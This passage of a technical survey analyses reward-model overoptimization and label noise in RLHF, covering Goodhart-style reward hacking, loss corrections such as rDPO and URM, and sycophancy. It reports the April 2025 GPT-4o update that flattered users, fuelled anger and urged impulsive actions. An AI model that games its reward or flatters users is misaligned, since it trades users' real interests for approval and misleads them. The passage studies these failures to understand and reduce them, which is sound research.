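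Their measured peaks closely followed this square-root-of-the-logarithm shape. The shape still held, with a slightly looser fit, when they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. This result applies to the curve's shape and not its height, because the gain their theory guarantees depends on the amount of noise. The reversed labels were also concentrated on close pairs, where the wrong answer is only slightly worse.

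### Why the true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each of the two ways of optimizing against a reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. The gain in gold reward was

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If the curve peaked at best-of-20, the entire gain would be gone by best-of-10,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

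The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. A similar curve describes DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

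Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More data helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once gave no improvement, while four times as much data gave a substantial one. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one.

The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

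They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy should reduce this kind of error. By their formula, splitting the same total distance d over k rounds of retraining adds b · d · log k to the gold reward, if a and b stay constant from round to round. Selection would still favor answers that the reward model overrates by chance.

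The gold model supplied all the labels, so any bias shared by human raters would add to the errors Gao and colleagues measured.

### Errors with heavy tails

The size of the rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true reward plus error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) The paper compares light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

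Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. The starting policy then gives an answer overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion tries. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves the same, raises the average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15. If the new policy instead gives answers overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 tries, the score gain is the same and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. If errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, gaining 10 points from error alone would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

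If the errors are heavy-tailed, then even the smallest KL budget allows a policy with an enormous score and no real improvement. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

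They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for answers written by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. A policy that output the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find more exploitable sequences, but these results don't suggest heavy tails.

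But light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Their example shows how little the error needs to depend on true reward. True reward is standard normal. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the score isn't biased in the usual sense. But a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. Answers that score at least 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average only 0.34.

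Rater bias creates a simpler kind of dependence. In the two-answer example, the padding makes one answer worse and also leads raters to overrate it.

### A formula for the damage

Dependence between score and quality is also what decides the outcome in the general formula that Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight

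w = exp(s/β) / average of exp(s/β),

where s is the reward model's score and the average is over the starting policy's answers. The weights average 1. The new policy's true reward is the old average of r · w, where r is the true reward, so the change is

gain in true reward = Cov(r, w).

This holds for any score, however wrong, and we can calculate the covariance using only answers from the starting policy. In the two-answer example with the length bias and β = 0.25, the concise answer has a weight of 0.61 and the padded one has a weight of 4.5. The covariance is −0.35, which matches the fall from 0.9 to 0.55.

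The formula also helps explain why the true reward can rise and then fall. When β is large, the weight is nearly linear in the score, so the policy improves if score and quality are correlated across all answers. As β shrinks, the weight concentrates on the answers with the highest scores, so a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still make the policy worse if the answers it scores highest are bad.

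An error in an answer's reward multiplies that answer's weight in the policy by exp(error/β), so a small β can turn even a rare mistake into the policy's usual answer. Such a mistake would hardly show up in a test set drawn from the starting policy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. The loss of true reward from optimizing the wrong score instead of the right one is at most

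C · (standard deviation of true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the score),

with both quantities measured on the starting policy's answers. The constant C can be as large as exp(2S/β)/β, where S is the largest absolute value of either reward. The bound guarantees that a small enough error does little harm, and the same paper uses it to show that averaging many reward models removes only the errors they don't share. As a number it is of little use. In the two-answer example at β = 0.25, C can exceed 200 even if one shifts both rewards to lie within half a point of zero, while the actual loss can't exceed 1.

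The researchers tested their formula for optimal gains on summarization and safety tasks but ran no experiments on reward hacking. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical optimum, while PPO and DPO stayed well below it. Real training may therefore also exploit a wrong score less efficiently than the formula implies. A developer with some trusted scores could still use the formula to compare reward models before training by scoring a sample of the starting policy's answers.

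### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within two days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

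The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI wrote that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but adding it to the reward follows the same arithmetic as the length bias. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above an agreeable answer, and user ratings score the agreeable answer 1.5 points above the correction. A weighted average of the two favors the agreeable answer once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight. This reversal can happen on prompts where users are wrong even if the ratings are informative on most prompts.

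The checks before release partly shared the reward's failure to detect sycophancy. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Its other tests of behavior also looked good, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

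OpenAI's account does not prove that the thumbs data caused the problem. The company called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI published no figures comparing training runs with and without the new signal. Random errors in the ratings are an unlikely explanation, though, since they would not be expected to favor agreement.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

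In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give one reason such ratings might be especially biased. People who rate answers to their own prompts sometimes believe the mistake in the prompt, and then prefer the answer that repeats it. The researchers conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than labels from independent raters would. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture on them.

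The paper's main result applies the covariance formula to a behavior instead of true reward. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training to the optimum makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when Cov(A, exp(s/β)) is positive. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting policy already agrees, and is zero if it never does.

At large β, the condition is that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters. They average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the reward model favors agreement on average exactly when this average is positive.

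Training can reduce sycophancy even when the agreeing answer wins most pairs. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so light training to maximize the score would make the policy a little less sycophantic.

To see how often public reward models favor agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. In some of these cases, the reward model may have failed to recognize the correct answer rather than favored agreement. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions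 that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n with a separate policy. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction. Across all prompts, the policy was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

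Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level:

penalty = β · log(average exp(s/β) of agreeing answers / average exp(s/β) of correcting answers),

or zero if that is negative. Applied to padding in the two-answer example, the penalty would be 0.5 points. It would bring the padded share back to the original 10%, but not down to the 0.2% that unbiased labels would have achieved.

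The researchers have not tested this penalty in training. It needs a detector that recognizes when the user is wrong and when an answer goes along with the mistake, including by implication or selective framing. Any errors in the detector would become part of the reward, and the policy could learn to exploit them too.

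## First view: correct the loss for mislabelled pairs

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a rater chose, so it is a binary classifier. Statisticians have long known how to train classifiers on partly mislabelled data, and several groups have applied these methods to preference pairs. The groups' central claim is that developers don't need correct labels if they know the pattern of errors.

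The two-answer example from the previous section shows why this is plausible. Careful raters chose the concise answer 73% of the time, and random flips at a rate of 20% lowered this to 64%. If an answer wins a share q of the comparisons in the flipped data, and e is the flip rate, careful raters would have chosen it with probability

(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

This gives 73% again, and the margin returns from 0.57 to 1. The reward is exactly right even though a fifth of the labels are wrong and nobody has identified which ones. The calculation needs no clean set, extra raters or second reward model.

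Most pairs have only one label, so developers can't apply the formula to each pair separately. They build it into the loss instead, and the methods differ in how they do this.

### Why the logistic loss is fragile

The logistic loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks against the label, even when the label is wrong. If the model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 4, a flipped label on that pair has 55 times the weight of a correct one. With one label in five flipped, the flipped labels together outweigh the correct ones, and the margin shrinks until the two balance at 1.39, the ceiling from the previous section. This happens even if careful raters would never choose the worse answer.

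A large model can also memorize individual pairs. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that flipped pairs are often among those the model badly misranks, which the logistic loss pushes it hardest to fit.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li prove that ordinary losses can keep the error near zero at flip rates approaching one half, provided that the data is plentiful and the model's internal representations of the two classes are far apart. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognize statements that express a particular trait. The average representations of the two classes were 18.3 units apart for one trait and 5.1 for another, and accuracy on the first trait held up at higher flip rates. They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-robust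 loss when it is small.

### Label smoothing

The simplest correction is label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). Write L(m) for the logistic loss −log σ(m) at margin m. The smoothed loss is

(1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m).

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, this equals L(m) + e · m, the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the margin. The added term lowers the weight of every pair by e. With e = 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39 and is negative at larger margins, so training doesn't push the model to become extremely confident about any label.

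But smoothing adds to the effect of the flips instead of undoing it, because the formula is exactly the average loss a developer would get by flipping another 20% of the labels. In the two-answer example, the first set of flips shrinks the margin from 1 to 0.57, and smoothing shrinks it again to 0.34. The better answer still scores higher, but the margin is further from its true value than it was without smoothing.

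### The unbiased correction

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the sign of the second term and rescaled the result:

[(1 − e) · L(m) − e · L(−m)]/(1 − 2e).

This method is called robust DPO (rDPO), and the same loss works for reward models. Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose the model gives the better answer in a pair a margin of 1, so the clean loss is 0.313. With a flip rate of e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which equals the clean loss of 0.313 apart from rounding.

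The rDPO loss simplifies to L(m) − e · m/(1 − 2e). The second term rewards a large margin, whereas cDPO penalizes one. At a flip rate of 20%, this term adds ⅓ to the weight of every pair, including flipped pairs, which therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction than they do under DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues answer that most labels are right, so on average the model moves in the right direction, and faster than under DPO.

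The correction can remove the systematic error that flips cause, but individual values of the corrected loss still vary widely. In the example above, their standard deviation is 0.67 at a flip rate of 20%, 2.4 at 40% and 5.0 at 45%. The correction can't restore the information that flips destroy, so more pairs are needed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of pairs their guarantee requires grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 100 at a flip rate of 45%. Flips raise the number of labels needed for close pairs by the same factor.

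When each pair has only one label, the bonus also lets a model that memorizes the labels lower the rDPO loss without limit by increasing its margins, because the weight never falls below e/(1 − 2e). The published guarantee rules this out by assuming the model's outputs are bounded.

In the main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They used 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, the same as DPO on clean labels. The correction also helped when they trained a separate reward model and then used PPO. The reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

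This was a favorable test because the researchers kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1 and, before adding the flips, always labelled the higher-scoring review as better. They also knew the flip rate.

### A loss that discounts badly misranked pairs

Wang and colleagues start from the flip formula in the previous section, which gives the reported label a probability of (1 − e) · σ(m) + e · σ(−m). Taking its negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives

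loss = −log[(exp(m) + a)/(exp(m) + 1)], with a = e/(1 − e).

They call this the unbiased reward model (URM) loss, and unbiased DPO (UDPO) when m is DPO's margin. Setting a to zero gives back the logistic loss.

Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in 2017, before it had its current name. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which leads to the same loss with e = 0.05. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also described this loss in 2024 but set it aside as biased, because its average over the flips doesn't equal the clean loss. A biased loss can still reach its minimum in the right place, though. With unlimited data and the correct flip rate, URM and rDPO lead to the same margins. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026) that the minimum is correct for a version of this loss in which each pair has its own flip rate.

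URM and rDPO treat badly misranked pairs very differently. The weight of a pair under URM is

exp(m)/(exp(m) + a) − exp(m)/(exp(m) + 1).

This weight is largest when m = ½ · log a, which is −0.69 at a flip rate of 20%, and falls towards zero on either side. Under the flip model, a label that contradicts a confident prediction is probably a flip, so URM gives it little weight. At a margin of −4, the weight is 0.05, compared with 0.98 under the logistic loss.

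The largest weight also shrinks as the assumed flip rate rises, from 1 for the logistic loss to 0.33 at 20% and 0.10 at 40%. Training therefore slows unless the developer raises the learning rate. Wang and colleagues offer normalized versions, α-URM and α-UDPO, which multiply the loss by a constant to keep the largest weight at 1.

The fading is a drawback early in training, because URM also ignores correct labels on pairs the model has ranked badly wrong.

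### Symmetric losses

The methods so far all need a flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid this with a loss ℓ for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same constant K at every margin. If labels flip at rate e, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − e) · ℓ(m) + e · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(m) + e · K.

Random label flips multiply the loss by one constant and add another. This doesn't change which reward function has the lowest loss, so the developer can train as if the labels were clean. Nishimori and colleagues call the resulting method symmetric preference optimization (SymPO).

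One such loss is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), which is the probability the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. It never exceeds 1, so a single flipped label can do only limited damage. The URM loss, suitably rescaled, becomes the sigmoid loss as the assumed flip rate approaches one half.

The table shows how strongly a pair affects training under each loss, assuming a 20% flip rate for losses that need one. A negative margin means the model disagrees with the label.

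| Loss | Margin −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (standard reward model, DPO) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| URM, UDPO | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. They trained small image classifiers on 10,000 pairs and measured how often these scored the larger digit higher. Without added label flips, the logistic loss reached 89.8% and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. At a flip rate of 40%, the logistic loss fell to 58.3% and the sigmoid loss to 68.8%, while another symmetric loss, the ramp loss, did slightly better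 at 70.8%. But symmetry isn't enough by itself, since a third symmetric loss, which is linear and unbounded, reached only 77.7% without added flips.

Developers can use the sigmoid loss without knowing the flip rate, but minimizing it recovers only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another. This is because the average loss keeps falling as an answer's margin grows, whether the answer wins 51% or 99% of its comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the correct order always leads to a policy that is better than the starting policy. This is a much weaker result than recovering the policy that clean labels would have produced.

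The paper also extends the guarantee to raters whose error rate depends on the position of the better answer. For example, raters might make no mistakes when the better answer is on the left and choose wrongly 30% of the time when it is on the right. If better answers are equally common on both sides, the errors are equivalent to random flips at a rate of 15%. This works if an answer's position is unrelated to its content. The extension doesn't cover one of the paper's own examples, raters who always prefer GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. Those raters are wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better, but the theorem requires error rates below one half.

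### ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO

Three related methods also reduce the influence of badly misranked pairs. Robust preference optimization (ROPO), from Liang and colleagues, uses a weighted mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses. The full method also filters out suspicious pairs and generates new answers to replace some of the data.

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu and colleagues, averages over a whole batch of pairs before taking the logarithm:

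loss = −β′ · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

The method multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divides the result by the batch average of σ(m)^(1/β′). A pair whose label has low probability under the model therefore counts for less than the other pairs in the batch. A smaller β′ strengthens this effect.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) sets a stricter standard, that a flipped pair's influence on the trained model should fall to zero as the pair becomes more clearly wrong. DPO, cDPO and rDPO fail this test, as the left-hand side of the table suggests. The paper says that Dr. DPO fails too, but by the formula above, a badly misranked pair's weight does fall to zero if the batch contains other pairs.

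Their method, Hölder-DPO, passes. It replaces the KL divergence implicit in the DPO loss with a different measure of distance, which multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by σ(m)^γ. With the default γ = 2, a pair at a margin of −4 keeps about 0.03% of its influence. The theory assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for obvious mistakes but not for close pairs, where a true margin of 1 means a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 27%.

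In one test, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual conversation dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate was 58.0% with DPO, 57.4% with rDPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 63.1% with Hölder-DPO. The methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model.

The method also estimates the flip rate, but the estimate depends on γ. When the true rate was 40% on the film-review task, the estimate ranged from 24% with γ = 2 to 44% with γ = 8. On the original HH-RLHF labels, the estimate was about 25%. When the researchers removed the most suspicious pairs from that dataset, plain DPO on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO on all of it. The loss was therefore more useful for finding labels to remove than for training the final policy.

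### How the corrections compare

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They first used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 20 answers, then had GPT-5 compare that answer with the starting policy's default output. They used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. On TL;DR with Llama-3.2-3B and 40% added flips, the win rate was 69.1% for the standard reward model, 69.9% with smoothing, 68.6% with the unbiased correction and 77.5% with URM. On HH-RLHF with Qwen-3-1.7B, URM reached 58.2%, but the standard reward model fell to 43.9%, which means its selected answers did worse than the default output.

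URM also beat the standard reward model on the original labels, though usually by less. On UltraFeedback without added flips, URM scored 72.5% and the standard model 68.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen-3-8B, the scores were 64.6% and 54.3%.

These tests show that URM is better at choosing among ordinary answers. Best-of-20 shifts the output distribution by a KL of only about 2, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a corrected reward model resists much harder optimization. The tests also use a language model as the judge, so a reward model that favors a feature the judge likes would do well.

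Nishimori and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DPO and its variants, using the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF. The two studies can't be compared directly, because Wang and colleagues measured win rates against the starting policy and Nishimori and colleagues measured them against reference answers, but the pattern within each study is informative.

| Loss | Wang and colleagues, no added flips | 40% added flips | Nishimori and colleagues, no added flips | 40% added flips |
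|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 84.3% | 79.7% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | – | – |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | – | – |
| ROPO's loss | – | – | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | – | – | 85.8% | 82.1% |

Smoothing made almost no difference in either study. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO by almost 15 points in one study but by only 0.1 points in the other.

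The training set-up may explain the conflict. Nishimori and colleagues trained for one pass over 20,000 pairs, which gives a model little chance to memorize flipped labels, and DPO lost only 5 points. They also set rDPO's flip rate to the share of labels they had flipped, so rDPO was the same as DPO when they flipped none. If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels would make 45% wrong, and a correction for 40% would be too small. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the best setting of each method.

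Their results also suggest that part of the gain has little to do with flipped labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls margins towards a fixed target, doesn't correct for flips, yet with Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 81.8% across both datasets and all flip rates, compared with 71.4% for DPO and 85.9% for UDPO. On TL;DR, UDPO beat DPO by 14 points even without added flips. Some of that lead may come from correcting errors already in the data, but any loss that keeps DPO from overfitting seems to achieve much of the gain.

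UDPO wasn't always the best either. On TL;DR with 40% flips, Dr. DPO won 82.9% of comparisons and UDPO won 77.2%.

The sigmoid loss had a smaller but more carefully measured advantage. Nishimori and colleagues generated answers with ten random seeds and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 63.3% without added flips and 60.7% with 40% added flips, while DPO fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. The sigmoid loss already led by 3 points before any flips were added, which is more than half of its final 5.2-point lead.

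### When the assumed flip rate is too high

Developers rarely know the exact flip rate, but Wang and colleagues prove that URM can tolerate an overestimate. It reaches the correct solution whenever the assumed rate is at least as high as the true one and below one half. In a simulation with a single pair, a loss set for 40% flips worked equally well when the true rate was 20%. On HH-RLHF, α-UDPO did best with a high assumed rate at every level of added flips, although UDPO without the normalization was more sensitive to the assumed rate.

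The proof assumes that careful raters would choose the better answer every time, which makes the ideal margin infinite, so a correction can't make the margin too large. But under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences between similar answers are far from certain, and the ideal margin is finite. In the two-answer example, with a true margin of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, a correction that assumes a 30% flip rate gives a margin of 1.71. If the assumed rate is above 36%, the margin grows without limit.

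The concise answer still ranks first, so overestimating the flip rate may not matter for best-of-n. But training a policy with a KL penalty would give a slight preference the effect of an overwhelming one, as if the developer had lowered β for that pair. The overestimate is harmless only if developers just need the order of the answers, or if raters' true preferences are close to certain.

### When the flip rate varies

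Flip rates also probably vary with content. Raters are likely to make more mistakes on a technical proof than on a greeting, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such noise. In a symmetric loss, a flip rate of e multiplies a pair's contribution by 1 − 2e. If technical pairs have a flip rate of 40% and casual ones 5%, the factors are 0.2 and 0.9, so a casual pair counts 4.5 times as much. A reward model that could rank every pair correctly would still do so, but a real one can't, and it would lose accuracy on technical pairs in order to fit the casual ones.

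Wang and colleagues argue that one setting can cover uneven noise if it is as high as the flip rate of the noisiest pair. Their argument again assumes that true preferences are certain, and requires every pair's flip rate to be below one half. The length bias in the two-answer example acts like a 77% flip rate on that pair, so no permitted setting is high enough.

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails. They scored each pair on features such as the average length of the two answers and the difference between their lengths, then reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold. This made almost all the labels wrong for some kinds of pairs and left the rest unchanged. The features did not depend on which answer was longer, so the experiment tested uneven noise rather than a preference for length.

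They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a version of HH-RLHF with unusually clear differences between the answers, and measured how many clean test pairs it ranked correctly.

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.0% |

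A model that learned the corrupted labels perfectly, including which kinds of pairs to reverse, would score about 90, 80, 70 and 60%. Most results are close to these figures. rDPO's correction helped when 10 or 20% of labels were reversed, but at 40% it did worse than no correction. On UltraFeedback at 40%, rDPO's accuracy was 47.7%, below chance and below DPO's 51.9%.

The corrected models had mixed results when judged by the answers they wrote. With 40% of labels reversed, rDPO's win rate against the starting policy was 54% on HH-RLHF, compared with 27% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, rDPO's win rate was 58% and DPO's was 64%.

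### Correcting a bias as if it were noise

A global correction enlarges every margin in the data, regardless of which answer is better. If raters share a bias, it also enlarges the margins that the bias created. In the two-answer example, length-biased raters choose the concise answer 38% of the time, which gives it a margin of −0.5, and no labels flip at random. If a developer nevertheless assumes a flip rate of 20%, the corrected estimate is that careful raters would choose the concise answer only (0.378 − 0.2)/0.6 = 30% of the time, and the margin becomes −0.87.

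| Assumed flip rate | Margin from careful raters with 20% flips | Margin from length-biased raters | Padded share with biased raters at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.5 | 45% |
| 20% | 1 | −0.87 | 78% |
| 30% | 1.71 | −1.43 | 97% |
| 40% | no limit | no limit, negative | 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to rDPO, URM and UDPO. A symmetric loss goes further and pushes the margin towards minus infinity without any assumed flip rate. Training stops long before the margin gets that far, but the loss still pushes it in the wrong direction.

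Correcting the loss can make the policy worse even when the flip rate is exactly right. When labels contain both the length bias and 20% random flips, the flips weaken the bias, and the policy pads 27% of its answers at β = 0.25. Correcting for exactly 20% recovers what raters would have chosen without random errors, as designed, but those choices include the length bias. This restores the raters' biased margin of −0.5 and raises the padded share to 45%.

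Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing the flip rate by testing the model on held-out pairs. This is sound for random flips, even if the held-out labels contain them too, because a reward model that ranks more pairs correctly will also match more of the noisy labels. But if the same raters labelled the held-out pairs, those labels share the raters' bias, and the best-scoring setting may be the one that reproduces that bias most closely.

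Wang and colleagues include social bias among the causes of noisy preferences. Their flip model can represent this bias if, for every pair, it reverses the label less than half the time. A bias that changes the majority label on some pairs is outside the model. To correct it, developers need information beyond a single flip rate, such as which pairs the raters probably misjudged.

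## Second view: find the unreliable labels one by one

If flip rates vary from pair to pair, the correction should vary too. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. Nearly every rater will reject an answer that moves an appointment to 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but raters may well disagree when one answer offers practical help and the other offers reassurance.

If developers knew the flip rate of each pair, they could apply the correction (q − e)/(1 − 2e) pair by pair and even undo a rater bias, which no global correction can do. In the two-answer example, the length bias acts like a 77% flip rate. With e = 0.77 and the biased raters' q of 0.38, the formula restores the 73% that careful raters would give the concise answer. However, it is difficult to find the rates, or at least the pairs where they are high.

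### Ten reward models judge each label

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders. They define a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher despite training on the opposite label. This can happen because labels on many similar pairs outweigh a single conflicting one.

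When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sound advice, and the pair's strength was −5.86. A pair with two equally reasonable follow-up questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.003. In a third pair, the rater chose a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over an answer that offered it, and the strength was 9.16.

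To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, then sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 96% of pairs in the strongest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the weakest. This is good evidence that strength tracks label quality, but GPT-4 favors long answers, and the reward models may share that bias.

In a second check, reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the data scored below chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels made that data about as useful as ordinary data. This is less convincing evidence that the labels were wrong, because any labels selected for contradicting the common pattern will teach a model the opposite of that pattern, even if they are correct.

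Wang and colleagues tried reversing the 10% of labels with the lowest strength, and also replacing every label with a probability, σ(strength). Under the second method, the chosen answer about studying gets a target of 0.3% instead of 100%. The loss is lowest when the new model's margin equals the strength, so the new model learns to imitate the average of the ten old ones. Averaging removes random differences caused by training order, but the new model still learns any bias that all ten share.

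The researchers then used the new reward model to train a policy based on Llama 2 7B. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo rated this policy's answer better 69 times and the standard RLHF answer better 7 times. On 100 ordinary requests for help, the result was closer, 24 to 16.

The uncorrected reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but not on GPT-4's labels. Held-out labels from the same raters can therefore make the worse model look better.

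### Two reward models that screen each other's data

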